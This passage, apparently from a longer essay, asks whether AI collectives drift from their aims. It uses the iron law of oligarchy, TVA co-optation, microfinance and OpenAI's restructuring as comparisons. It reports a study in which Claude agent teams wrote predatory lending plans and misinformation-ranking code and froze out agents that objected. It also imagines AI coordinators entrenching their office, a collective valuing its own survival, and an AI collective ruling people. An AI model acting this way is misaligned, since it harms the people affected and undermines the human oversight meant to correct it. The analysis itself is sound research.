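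An AI instance could have a goal of this sort without any interest in money or status. OpenAI attributed some of GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct to its eagerness to complete its task. If each instance is eager to complete its own task, two instances that need the same machine have conflicting goals, even though their weights are identical. An instance that cared equally about all the collective's tasks would let the more urgent task go first. I expect current models to fall somewhere in between, but this is a guess.

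Instructions can also give copies different goals. A collective might tell one instance to cut the water budget and another to defend the supply, in the hope that their argument will produce a good plan. That may work well, as it often does between opposing lawyers. But each instance is then supposed to pursue something narrower than the collective's aim, and somebody has to combine the results. Patel himself wonders whether an automated firm might give better-performing departments more money and computing power, as the planner did in the water example.

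The claim about judgment is weaker than the claim about motives, because good judgment doesn't help much when someone lacks the relevant fact. In the 1950s the economist Jacob Marschak began to study what he called teams, groups whose members share one goal but have different information. Such a group still has to decide who should learn what, and each message takes time or other resources.

Suppose a river can safely take 100 kilograms of a pollutant a day. A manager asks five instances to design one factory each. Each instance looks up the river's limit and settles on a daily discharge of 30 kilograms, which seems comfortably low, but together the factories discharge 150. Any of the five would have seen the problem at once if it had read all the plans. The manager could have prevented it by writing a limit of 20 kilograms into each order, but only if it had thought of the river when it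 divided the work.

Patel would reply that copies can share knowledge far more completely than people can. He expects a central AI to absorb everything its copies learn, and expects models to exchange their internal representations directly, with almost no miscommunication. This would help if it worked, but absorbing everything takes computing power, and an instance that reviewed every plan in full would lose much of what the division of labor had saved. Patel suggests in a footnote that firms may want to keep communication between copies narrow, because a narrow channel forces them to compress what they know into something useful. But whoever compresses that knowledge has to guess which details won't matter and leave them out.

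### The same model alone and in a team

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared a single instance of a model with a team of instances of the same model in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. Most of the authors work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models they mainly tested. The team members had no salaries or careers to protect, so the experiment is a fairly good test of what dividing work does without those conflicts of interest.

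Shen and colleagues based ten of their 12 scenarios on conduct that a US federal agency had acted against, and presented each as a request to a consulting firm. In one, a bank wanted to raise its profits from consumer loans and mentioned that its most profitable customers were often poor or belonged to minorities. The other two were programming jobs. One was to recommend news articles from a collection in which false articles drew more views on average. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

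In the consulting teams, managers, specialists and interns sent emails to the contacts on their lists, and a communication director wrote the final proposal. The single instance received the same request and a list of the roles, and had to simulate a discussion among them before writing its report. In the programming teams, a project manager split the job into tickets for coders, who asked one another for approval. The single programmer could take more rounds because it did the whole job. Shen and colleagues ran each consulting scenario 15 times and each programming job 50 times.

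Seven AI models from different providers graded the consulting proposals on business and ethics, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The business grade followed the criteria of consulting competitions. The ethics grade followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how its models should behave, and covered matters such as discrimination, safety and privacy. Shen and colleagues tested the programs, which didn't need graders, by running them on new data. They measured views and the share of false articles for the article programs, and cost per patient and the share of missed cases for the sepsis programs.

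With Claude Opus 4.1, teams on average did better on business and worse on ethics than single instances. In the ten consulting scenarios, the single instance's ethics grade was 2.92 points higher than the team's. Some of this gap came from refusals, which single instances made more often and which received nearly full marks for ethics. When Shen and colleagues left out every refusal, the gap was still 2.27 points.

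AI graders might be biased toward cautious wording, so Shen and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to rate 74 of the proposals. The crowdworkers judged what each proposal would do if a company carried it out, without knowing whether a team had written it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the teams averaged 0.38 and the single instances 0.72. The AI graders' averages for the same proposals were 0.42 and 0.85, a larger gap. Only one crowdworker rated each proposal, so agreement between raters can't be measured.

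### How the teams lost their constraints

In a blog post of the same title, Shen and colleagues report that a single instance of Opus 4.1 refused to target the bank's most profitable customers, which it called predatory lending, and proposed programs to improve customers' finances. A team proposed finding customers in low-income zip codes and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single instance scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics in this scenario, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

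Shen and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that the teams lost ethical constraints when they divided up the work. A manager split the job into tasks, and whatever it didn't write into a task tended to disappear. Agents with broad roles raised concerns, but those with narrow roles, such as financial projections or web searches, did their part without considering the purpose. A single instance given the whole problem always reasoned explicitly about the ethics.

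One of the news programs is an extreme case. The assignment called for many views but less than 5 percent misinformation. One agent in the team described the program as minimizing misinformation, but another wrote code that ranked articles higher the more false they seemed, and 88 percent of the program's top 50 articles were false. The single instance in the matching run also missed the target, with 20 percent, but its code penalized falsehood, consistent with its description. The team's result looks like a programming mistake, since a sensible person is unlikely to choose to rank articles that way. Nobody caught it because different agents wrote the description and the code.

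Agents that saw a problem often failed to change the outcome. In the consulting teams, agents busy with their own tasks ignored emails that raised ethical concerns, then left the objectors out of later emails. When an agent refused to take part, its colleagues stopped writing to it and sent their own work to agents that were still contributing. This made the agent that collected the contributions less likely to produce a refusal. A team can therefore continue with work that would stop if an agent working alone refused to do it.

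Other agents added warnings to the harmful plan but let it stand. In one version of the bank's plan, the team's ethical concerns became a recommendation to keep records that would help the bank defend itself against regulators. The programmers' reviews were little better. One coder had written a fairly balanced ranking method, yet approved a colleague's script that maximized misinformation. Shen and colleagues suspect that a reviewer may even make things worse, because each agent can assume that someone else is responsible for the ethics.

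This explanation is plausible, but it rests on reading transcripts. A good experiment would change one thing at a time, for instance by copying the full constraint into every subtask to see whether the gap closes. Shen and colleagues list experiments on remedies among their contributions and say that simple review did not close the gap, but they give no results from those experiments. The roles may also have affected the result separately from the division of work, since each was meant to help the team achieve the best possible outcome.

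### How general the effect is

The gap depended heavily on the model. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had specifically tested for safety in agentic work. The table gives the AI team's average score minus the single instance's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
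|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |

In consulting and sepsis treatment, the ethics gap nearly closed, and the teams lost most of their business advantage. In news recommendation, ethics scores rose by about 0.21 for both single instances and teams, so the gap between them stayed the same. This gives some support to Patel's point about judgment, since a better-trained model can apparently follow a constraint even when its task doesn't mention it, though not in every kind of work. Averages can also hide bad runs. In the scenarios about a car plant and an election, Opus 4.5 teams still produced a few proposals with very low ethics scores.

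Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps about as large as Opus 4.1's, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed little or none. Shen and colleagues also graded the OpenAI models by OpenAI's own published standards and found a gap in only some scenarios. These results are not very reassuring, because single instances of GPT-4.1 already scored low on ethics, which left little room for teams to score lower, and GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send their emails in the right format. Still, the main result holds for some models, not for models in general. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

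Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consulting teams of 3 to 16 agents, some hierarchical and some flat, with different mixtures of roles and connections between agents. None of these differences changed the scores much. This is slight evidence against the idea that missing information was the main problem, since better-connected agents should then have done better. Perhaps an agent that receives a warning still ignores it when it has nothing to do with the agent's own task.

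The agents' instructions had a clearer effect. In some teams, Shen and colleagues told a share of the agents to ignore ethics. As the share of agents with ordinary instructions rose, the team's ethics score rose and its business score fell. Mixed teams never achieved the best available combinations of the two scores. So identical weights did not keep the copies in agreement once their instructions differed.

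Shen and colleagues compared a team with an individual and started each run afresh, so none of these figures measures drift. A collective that behaved like the Opus 4.1 teams would do so from its first day, making this conduct part of its baseline. A fresh instance might still reject the conduct, since the single instance refused the bank's request even though it had the same weights as the team that planned the loans.

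Drift could begin if the collective remembered how its teams had worked. In the experiment, agents stopped emailing a colleague that had raised a concern, but it was back on the contact list in the next run. A collective with a shared memory might save the shorter list because the work had gone faster without the objector. The next team would then start without that role, and its instructions might not show that the role had ever existed.

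## Do the people who run an organization come to run it for themselves?

Someone has to keep a team's contact list, and that person can leave an objector off it. In 1911 the sociologist Robert Michels argued that administrative powers like this accumulate until a few officials control even a party devoted to equality. He called this the iron law of oligarchy. An oligarchy here means a small group that controls an organization and that the other members cannot in practice remove.

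Michels's main case was the German Social Democratic Party (SPD). He joined it as a student and held several administrative posts in it, according to Tolbert and Hiatt's *On Organizations and Oligarchies*. The SPD was then the strongest socialist party in the world and promised to make the German state democratic, so if any large party could govern itself democratically, it should have been able to.

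### From delegation to control

*Oligarchy*, a long excerpt from Michels's book, starts with the problem of size. Ten thousand members can't meet to settle every question, so they appoint delegates. At first they control the delegates closely. The early leagues of Italian farm workers required a leader to win four-fifths of the vote, and to get written authority signed by every member before he negotiated over wages. Any member could inspect the accounts, partly so that everyone would learn enough bookkeeping to take over the leadership. Many early English trade unions chose delegates by rotation or by lot.

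These safeguards lapsed as the work became harder. Delegates now needed specialized knowledge and some skill at public speaking, and members no longer wanted to leave the choice to chance. In 1906 a school for party and union officials opened in Berlin. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 52 were experienced employees of the labor movement, 49 got jobs in the movement as soon as the course ended, and 40 went back to manual labor. Michels thought such schools widened the gap between leaders and members, although nobody intended this.

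Officials also learned things about the party that members had no time to learn. Members supervised everything in principle, but in practice they had to settle for summary reports and an occasional committee of inquiry. Drochon describes further advantages in *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy*. Officials ran the party's newspapers, could travel at its expense to argue their case, and had more practice than anyone else at speaking and organizing.

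Most members put up with this. Michels estimated that between a tenth and a thirtieth of a party's voters enrolled in a local branch, and far fewer came to meetings. He thought the majority was glad that others would take the trouble to look after its affairs. Members also distrusted newcomers, and a man who had carried his party card for eight or ten years might still count as a "young" member in his branch. If members objected, a leader could threaten to resign. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament gave up their seats after a disagreement with the rank and file about the general strike. Voters re-elected all but three.

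Michels thought the main cause of oligarchy was that leaders were indispensable. Nobody else could do their work at short notice, and members knew it. He argued that oligarchy would arise even if leaders did not tend to consolidate their own interests and followers were not grateful to them.

### From control to a change of aims

Size, expertise and deference explain who holds power in a party, but not what they will do with it. Leaders whom nobody can remove might still pursue the original aim faithfully, perhaps more steadily than the members would. To show that oligarchy leads to drift, Michels also had to show that officials come to want something else.

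Michels's reason was largely economic. A worker who became an official left the factory and lived on a party salary. Tolbert and Hiatt quote Michels's remark that for such leaders the loss of their positions "would be a financial disaster". Officials therefore became reluctant to do anything that might provoke the state into breaking up the party. The survival of the party, which was supposed to be a means to socialism, became an end in itself. Michels used this to explain why the European socialist parties did not oppose the First World War, even though their doctrine seemed to require them to. The parties depended on the national state for their own existence.

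According to Drochon, Michels believed that the leaders had the best intentions. An official could sincerely think, year after year, that socialism needed a strong party and that the party had to be careful that year.

This half of the argument is weaker than the half about power. In a letter of December 1910, Max Weber, Michels's mentor, disputed his claim that power is always conservative, pointing out that the Jacobins' power in the French Revolution had a revolutionary effect. Weber also questioned whether the economic interests of leaders and members had to conflict. Later critics added that the SPD's members may have wanted better living conditions more than a revolution. If so, the party's leaders became cautious in response to the members. The founders might still have objected to that caution, which would make it mission drift, but oligarchy would not be the cause.

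Michels may also have overestimated how docile workers were. He was active in Marburg, where the party's few members were mostly artisans and independent craftsmen. Many were printing workers, who looked up to university-educated men like him. Drochon notes that factory workers in the big cities were more defiant.

Darcy Leach addressed the confusion between power and aims in a 2005 article, *The Iron Law of What Again?*. If researchers define oligarchy as conservatism or goal displacement, they can't call a radical group an oligarchy even when a small elite dominates it. If they look only at the formal structure, they miss an elite that works outside it. Leach's definition depends on whether the few hold their power legitimately. By that definition, a coordinating instance appointed under an AI collective's founding instructions would not be an oligarch at the start, but it could become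 one by taking over decisions that the instructions had left to others.

### Organizations that escaped

The best-known exception to the iron law is the International Typographical Union, a union of American printers that Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied in *Union Democracy* (1956). Two lasting factions competed for office, the leaders changed fairly often, and ordinary members took an interest in the union's politics. Members elected the top officials directly and could force a referendum, so the leaders did not fully control the agenda. Officials earned little more than working printers, so they had less to lose if they were voted out. Printers also worked odd hours and spent their free time with one another, so they often talked about the union.

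Tolbert and Hiatt point out that a single case can't show which of these features mattered most, but research on worker-owned cooperatives supports the importance of some of them. In 1979 Joyce Rothschild-Whitt described cooperatives that kept differences in reward small and rotated jobs so that nobody had a monopoly on expertise. They also selected members with similar values and made all their main decisions by consensus. Consensus is impractical for most organizations because, as Coleman observed, a body in which every member has a veto can act only when everyone agrees.

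The printers show that a large organization can avoid oligarchy, at least for a time. Zald and his student Roberta Ash argued in 1966 that a movement's organization does not inevitably become more conservative or preoccupied with survival. They argued that it responds to public feeling, rival organizations, and its own successes and failures, and that it may split or become more radical.

Voss and Sherman (2000), in *Breaking the iron law of oligarchy*, looked at American unions, which many scholars regarded as a textbook case of Michels's conservatism. Some local unions had nevertheless adopted radical goals and tactics. Voss and Sherman interviewed organizers and compared these locals with others that had changed little. They identified three factors behind the change:

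- a political crisis in the local that brought in new leaders
- leaders who had been activists outside the labor movement and took its decline as a reason to change
- pressure for innovation from the international union, the parent body of the locals

The evidence from business corporations is mixed. In 1932 Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means argued, much as Michels had, that managers of companies with thousands of small shareholders could run the firm for their own benefit because no shareholder had enough votes to stop them. If that were generally true, firms with a few large owners should do better. Tolbert and Hiatt report that several studies did find higher profits and productivity in such firms, while others found no relation. So managers who are free to serve themselves don't always do so in ways that measurably lower profits or productivity. Competitors and the threat of a takeover may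 restrain them, but a ruling collective would face neither.

### Volunteers who share a record

Officials' salaries are central to Michels's account of political parties, so his law might not apply to unpaid volunteers. Shaw and Hill (2014) tested this in *Laboratories of Oligarchy* by studying wikis, websites that users write and edit together. Wikis are also the closest human parallel to an AI collective with a shared memory, because their members work mainly by changing a common record.

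Shaw and Hill studied 683 of the largest wikis on Wikia, a company that hosted wikis on all sorts of subjects. Anybody could open an account and contribute. The data covered every edit from Wikia's founding in 2004 to April 2010. They examined how the position of administrators, the users with formal authority, changed as a wiki gained contributors.

| Prediction for a growing wiki | Estimate |
|---|---|
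| It becomes less likely to add new administrators | For each log-unit increase in registered contributors (about 2.7 times as many, on a natural logarithm), the odds were 0.81 times as high |
| Administrators do more of the administrative work | 1 percent more accounts went with 3 percent more administrative edits by administrators, at the same total of such edits |
| Administrators undo more work by experienced users | 1 percent more accounts went with 5 percent more of these reversals, at the same number of edits by experienced users |

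All three estimates fit Michels's argument. On average, a small group that was there from the beginning kept the positions of authority and used them to restrict other experienced members. The pattern did not depend on salaries, or on a chain of command, since many of these wikis had little formal bureaucracy. The administrators may still have had something to protect, such as their standing among other users and their years of work. Some wikis seemed much more democratic than average, and Shaw and Hill left the reasons to later research.

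The evidence about power is better than the evidence about aims. Only the reversals are evidence of a conflict over what a wiki should contain, and they don't show who was right. An administrator who deletes an experienced user's work may be imposing personal taste or defending the wiki's original purpose against someone who has lost sight of it. A researcher looking for drift would have to compare the wiki's content with what its founders set out to write.

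### Power without officials

A large collective of copies would still need some instances to assign work, summarize reports, and decide what stays in the shared memory. These coordinators would have the informational advantages that Michels described. Those advantages might be larger than in his case, because a socialist worker in 1911 could read an opposition newspaper or ask a friend in another branch, while a new instance has only its instructions and the files it opens.

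The English unions stopped choosing delegates by lot because the work had become difficult and members differed in ability. Fresh copies of one model have the same ability, so a collective of them could choose a new coordinator by lot every hour, and each could do the job as soon as it had read the files. The collective could also copy a coordinator's whole context to several other instances. Michels's principal cause of oligarchy, the indispensability of leaders, would then not apply to any single instance.

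The pattern might still hold for a role, even if its holders keep changing. Suppose the AI instances that coordinate a water supply keep the only complete file on which pumps depend on which power lines, so district instances have to ask them before shutting down a pump. To save time, the coordinators begin to settle routine cases without consulting the districts and write this into the procedure. A year later the coordinators decide nearly everything, although different instances have held the role each day. Their power comes from the file and a set of permissions, so replacing the current coordinators would not return any of it to the districts.

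Deference could carry over as well, though it would come from training rather than gratitude to an old leader. Developers train models to follow instructions, so an instance might obey a coordinator's message much as it would obey a user's. Open accounts would not be enough to prevent this. The Italian farm workers could read their league's books and had a reason to, because the money was theirs, but an instance would read a collective's books only if its task required it.

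### What could take the place of a salary?

Even if power did collect in a coordinating role, the original aim might still be safe, because an AI coordinator would have no salary to protect. The rest of Michels's argument would apply only if something else made the coordinator value its position, or the collective's survival, above that aim.

Role instructions could directly give an AI instance a motive to protect its office. An instance told to keep the planning office running might argue against a plan to close it, even though the instance would lose nothing itself. Such a motive is easier to remove than a salary, because someone can rewrite the instructions. But coordinators would probably write many of the collective's instructions, perhaps including those of their own successors. Each might add a line to protect an arrangement that had worked well, and after a hundred successors the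 office could be very hard to close.

Companies have a similar problem when chief executives also chair the boards that are supposed to supervise them. Tolbert and Hiatt cite studies that link this arrangement to higher executive pay and more fraudulent financial reporting. An AI collective could easily have separate instances write the coordinators' instructions, but those instances would still depend on the coordinators' reports to know how things were going.

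A long context might have a similar effect without any instruction. After directing a project for weeks, an instance would have a context full of its own plans and the reasons for them. It might judge a new proposal by how well it fitted those plans, as an experienced official might. If a fresh instance judged the proposal differently, restarting the coordinator might be enough to correct this, unless the coordinator had written the summary that the fresh instance read.

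A wish to keep running is the substitute closest to Michels's idea. A model might learn something like a fear of ending from human writing. It might also want to keep running so that it can finish its task. This second motive should be weak among copies, because a successor with the same weights and good notes would finish the task in much the same way. An instance would have a reason to stay in its post only if it expected the successor to decide differently, or if it cared about being the one to finish the task.

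The motive is stronger for the collective as a whole. Almost any aim is easier to pursue if the collective continues to exist, and every instance could accept this, whether or not it coordinated others. The collective could therefore come to put its survival above its aim without having an oligarchy. It might also lack the internal opposition found in the SPD, where members' interests differed from the officials' and some members complained.

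An AI collective in control would also have to behave differently from the SPD to survive. The SPD was cautious because the German state could suppress it. The collective would have no state above it, like a party that won power by revolution. The main threat to it might be the people it ruled, and if it was founded to serve them, protecting itself could mean acting against that aim.

We can't learn from human studies how strong any of these substitutes would be, because every official in them was a person with a life outside the job. An experiment could vary one condition at a time across groups of AI instances that work together over many rounds. Some groups would keep one coordinator and others would rotate the role. In some, the coordinator would write its successor's instructions. The researchers would then offer each group a change that clearly served its aim but abolished the coordinating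 role, and count how often the group accepted. If groups that rotated the role refused as often as groups that kept one coordinator, the cause would more likely be the files or instructions than any one instance's long experience.

A ruling AI collective might find this process harder to reverse than did the unions that Voss and Sherman studied. Those locals changed with the help of a parent union and leaders who had gained political experience elsewhere. The collective would have no parent body, and after a crisis its new coordinator would be another copy reading the same files. The closest thing to an outsider would be a fresh instance given only the founding instructions, but the coordinators would decide whether to start one and who would see its answer.

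## Does dependence on money and allies bend a mission?

The German socialists grew cautious partly because the state could suppress their party. Outsiders can change an organization's aims even if its leaders want nothing for themselves. They can do so without threatening anyone, often just by controlling something the organization needs, such as money, votes or access to a district.

An organization may make concessions to the people it depends on for money or support, or imitate organizations those people already accept. A whole field can also drift without any organization changing its aims, if organizations that serve the mission less but earn more grow faster than the rest. This selection could continue in an AI collective that had no outsiders left to please.

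### Concessions

Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to control floods, generate electricity and develop a poor region. Private power companies fought it, so it needed local support. It promised to work through local institutions and left much of its farm program to the state agricultural colleges, whose advisers already visited farmers in every county. The colleges had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby influenced mostly by better-off farmers.

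Selznick's 1949 study, *TVA and the Grass Roots*, also describes what the agency gave in return. The colleges' allies inside the TVA came to defend the colleges' interests as if they were the agency's own. The farm program did little for tenants and black farmers. The TVA sided against other federal agencies that the Farm Bureau disliked, and it dropped an early policy of publicly owning a protective strip of land around its reservoirs. Selznick called this co-optation, in which an organization takes outsiders into its leadership or policy-making to avert a threat to its stability. Formal co-optation gives the outsiders a visible position but little power, while informal co-optation gives them power that nobody publicly admits.

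The TVA and its electricity program both survived, so the bargain may have been worthwhile. In *On Sustaining Research Agendas*, Selznick (2015) looked back on the book fifty years later and warned against letting co-optation compromise too many of an organization's goals, which suggests he could accept some concessions. *Power Plays*, a later historical reanalysis of the TVA, gives more weight to open conflict among New Deal factions and to "ruthless domination". On that account, some of what looks like gradual change in the TVA's mission may have been the defeat of one faction by another.

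Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik turned such observations into a general theory, resource dependence, in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). An organization depends more on a supplier when it badly needs the resource, when the supplier can freely decide who gets it, and when there are few other suppliers. The TVA needed farm advisers in every county, the colleges decided what those advisers did, and no other supplier had any. By the same reasoning, a charity with a thousand small donors is freer than one that gets the same amount from a single foundation. An organization can manage its dependence by looking for other suppliers, merging with the one it has, or offering it a seat on the board, which is a form of co-optation.

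The people an organization is supposed to serve often have very little of this power. *Purpose, Commitment and Coordination Around Small Wins* (Wolf and Mair, 2019) points out that unhappy funders can leave more easily than beneficiaries, who frequently have nowhere else to go. A manager who has to disappoint one group therefore risks less by disappointing the beneficiaries.

### Imitation and selection

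In 1983 Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell explained why organizations in the same field become alike. Governments and funders may require a certain form. Managers who don't know what works copy organizations that seem successful, and professionals who trained at the same schools bring the same ideas to different employers. An organization can adopt a new form for any of these reasons even if the new form works no better than the old one. DiMaggio and Powell expected more copying among organizations with ambiguous goals, where goal displacement is also hardest to notice.

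An organization's aims can change when it copies a system designed for another purpose. A charity that adopts a bank's accounting system to reassure donors may gradually start to judge its success as a bank would.

Michael Hannan and John Freeman offered a different explanation in 1977. They argued that existing investments, habits and internal politics make it hard for organizations to change, so a field changes largely because some organizations grow and others shrink or die. Suppose half of a city's clinics treat anyone, while the other half turn away patients who can't pay and use the extra income to open branches. After twenty years most of the city's clinics turn poor patients away, but no clinic has changed its policy, so a researcher who interviewed the staff about their aims would find no drift.

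### Why loan size stands in for service to the poor

Microfinance institutions lend small sums to poor people, who usually have no collateral to offer an ordinary bank. They are a good test of these ideas because they have a fairly clear mission, they face pressure to cover their own costs, and many of them publish accounts. Muhammad Yunus, who founded the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, held that better-off clients crowd out poorer ones in any credit scheme. The economic reason is that a $1,000 loan earns ten times as much as a $100 loan at the same interest rate, but takes much less than ten times the staff time.

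Researchers usually look for such crowding out in the size of the average loan, because poor people tend to borrow less. A lender can calculate the average from the total it has lent and its number of borrowers, which it already knows. Finding out how poor each client is would take a survey.

Average loan size is a doubtful measure of mission drift. Clients whose businesses succeed may take larger loans, which is what the lender hoped for. The average can also rise while the lender keeps all its poor clients. If a lender with 1,000 clients who each owe $100 adds 100 shopkeepers who each owe $2,000, its average loan rises from $100 to about $273. And if the lender replaced half its poor clients with less poor ones who wanted loans of the same size, the average would not change.

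Loan size doesn't show how a lender treats its clients either. When Banco Compartamos in Mexico sold shares to the public in 2007, a handful of people made $450 million. Much of the argument that followed was about its interest rates and profits, and a lender can raise its rates without making larger loans.

### What the microfinance studies found

*Financial Performance and Outreach* (Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch, 2007) compared 124 lenders in 49 countries, divided by lending method. Individual lenders make ordinary loans to one person. Solidarity lenders lend to members of a group of 3 to 10 people, who must cover the loan if one of them can't repay. Village banks do the same with a single large group at each branch.

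| | Individual lenders | Solidarity lenders | Village banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the sample | 56 | 48 | 20 |
| Average loan | $1,220 | $431 | $149 |
| Borrowers who are women | 46% | 75% | 88% |
| Return on assets | +1% | −5% | −8% |
| Subsidized share of funding | 11% | 28% | over a third |

The table fits Yunus's worry, since the only type of lender that made a profit on average also made the largest loans. The results within each type were mixed. Individual lenders that covered their own costs tended to make smaller loans and lend more to women, the opposite of what Yunus feared. Larger individual and solidarity lenders made larger loans and lent less to women, and older individual lenders also did worse on some of these measures. Among village banks, neither size nor age was strongly related to whom they served.

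Cull and colleagues had only one observation per lender, mostly from 2002, so they could not track changes in any lender over time. They had also chosen lenders with good data and a strong commitment to covering their own costs, and they expected the trade-offs to be starker at other lenders. Lenders can also move between columns of the table. The Grameen Bank and Bolivia's BancoSol, two pioneers of group lending, had both switched to individual loans by the time of the study.

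In *Microfinance Mission Drift?*, Mersland and Strøm (2010) followed 379 lenders in 74 countries over time, using rating agencies' reports from 1998 to 2008 that usually gave four years of data per lender. After adjustment for purchasing power, the average loan was smaller in 2007 than in 1999, although income per person in developing countries nearly doubled between 1998 and 2008. Older lenders did not make larger loans than younger ones. Group lending and rural lending both increased. The only sign of drift was that fewer lenders reported a preference for female clients.

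They explained this with a simple model of a bank's profits. If we leave out deposits and risk, it comes to this:

average loan = (profit per client + running cost per client) ÷ interest margin

The interest margin is the rate the lender charges minus the rate it pays for the money it lends. Suppose the margin is 20 percent and each client costs $60 a year to serve. The lender breaks even with an average loan of $300. To make a profit of $20 per client, it needs an average loan of $400, which may exclude its poorest clients. But if it instead cuts its costs to $40 per client, it can make the same profit with an average loan of $300.

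The data fit the model. The average loan rose with both profit and cost per client, and cost had the larger effect. Mersland and Strøm concluded that pressure for profit pushes lenders away from the poor, but that lenders had offset this effect by cutting their operating costs. A lender could therefore start moving away from the poor once it has no more costs to cut.

*Mission Drift in Microfinance* (2009) examined 600 lenders in 84 countries and reported signs of drift among those that were commercializing rapidly. Their average loans grew as they took on wealthier clients. This is consistent with finding no drift in the industry as a whole, since an average can hide a fast-changing minority.

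The reassuring result warrants caution for two more reasons. Investors and donors commonly judge lenders by average loan size, so the lenders in Mersland and Strøm's sample, which had mostly sought ratings to attract outside money, had a reason to keep that number low. Mersland and Strøm's averages also count each lender once, whatever its size. Cull and colleagues cite an estimate that the 30 largest of 234 leading lenders served more than 90 percent of the group's clients. If lenders with larger loans grow faster, most borrowers could end up with such lenders while the average lender stays the same. This kind of selection would also explain why Cull and colleagues found larger loans at larger lenders. Their data cannot show whether growth had changed those lenders or whether they had made larger loans from the start.

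Dependence on outsiders can also protect a mission. Village banks served the poorest clients even though they lost money on average, because donors and governments kept subsidizing them.

### Enterprises with two aims

Many microfinance lenders are social enterprises, organizations that pursue a social aim by selling something. Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair (2014), in *The governance of social enterprises*, distinguished two types. A differentiated enterprise keeps its business separate from its social work, like a charity that runs a shop to pay for a shelter. An integrated enterprise earns its income through its social work, like a lender whose income comes from the poor people it wants to help.

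In *How Social Enterprises Can Protect Mission and Deliver Profit*, a summary of their work, Maretich explains that each type can drift in its own way. The charity may use the shop's profits to open more shops. The lender has no separate social budget to divert, but it may start lending to the wrong people or on terms that leave borrowers worse off. This would not show up in its sales figures, so somebody has to check what its staff do in the field.

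Wolf and Mair describe the same danger in firms that exist to employ disabled people. Such a firm may come to prefer workers who are productive under pressure, much as Scott's agencies preferred the clients who appealed to donors. It can also drift in the other direction, neglecting its finances until it has to close.

Ebrahim and colleagues give the board of directors the main responsibility for balancing the two aims. This is hard because a board has to answer for two kinds of results to several groups that want different things. Wolf and Mair doubt that boards and special legal forms are enough. They report that few social enterprises have beneficiaries on their boards, and that some for-profit enterprises add a nonprofit arm mainly to show outsiders their commitment.

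### OpenAI's change of structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that meant to develop AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its 2018 charter, it accepted a primary fiduciary duty to humanity and promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any other careful project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. It defined such intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It also expected the mission to need substantial resources.

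In 2019 OpenAI set up a company under its nonprofit's control to raise money from investors, with a cap on their returns. In December 2024 it proposed turning this company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Under that plan, the nonprofit would have lost control. After discussions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. In October 2025 the company became a public benefit corporation with no cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns a minority of the company but appoints its directors and can remove them.

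Resource dependence explains much of OpenAI's restructuring. The company said in 2024 that investors putting in so much money wanted ordinary shares. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, made part of its 2025 investment conditional on OpenAI restructuring by the end of that year. Imitation may also have contributed, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the new structure partly by saying that other AI companies, such as Anthropic and xAI, had adopted it.

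The attorneys general were a counterweight that most of the microfinance lenders probably lacked. Delaware's terms require the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety and security. The nonprofit's safety committee can stop the release of a model, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. OpenAI must also give notice before making major changes to its governance.

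Critics doubted that these powers would matter in practice. In the April 2025 open letter *Not For Private Gain*, former employees, legal scholars and others had already asked the attorneys general to block the earlier plan. When OpenAI completed the final version, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control illusory, because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Almost all of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board at that time, so using these powers would mostly have meant overruling their own decisions.

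OpenAI argues that its mission hasn't changed and that pursuing it costs far more than donors would ever give. An organization that can't afford leading research has little influence over how the technology turns out. The Foundation's shares could also pay for a lot of charitable work. The argument is serious, and the charter's remark about resources supports it. But it resembles the German party official's argument that socialism needed a strong party, and it could justify almost any concession to an investor.

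*From mission drift to practice drift* treats drift in social enterprises as unintended, unnoticed and unwanted. By that standard, OpenAI's restructuring was not drift, because it was deliberate and public, though it could make later drift more or less likely. OpenAI's founders disagree about whether the change was drift or adaptation. Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its purpose, and OpenAI replied by publishing early emails to show that he had accepted the need for a for-profit company.

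Decisions in which the mission and the money clearly conflict would be better evidence. If the company has adapted, we should see the nonprofit's directors sometimes overrule the company's managers at a substantial cost to investors, and see the company keep the charter's promise to help a competitor even when doing so is expensive. If it has drifted, its priorities should follow the wishes of whoever provides the next round of funding, while its official statements barely change. A delayed product would be weak evidence either way, since a company with no social mission might also delay a product to avoid lawsuits.

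### What would remain after a takeover

An AI collective in control would have no investors and no need to please customers. Even if nobody could remove it, though, it might still need people to run the power stations for a while. Engineers it could not replace might win concessions, as the agricultural colleges did from the TVA. This dependence would end once the collective could do their work itself.

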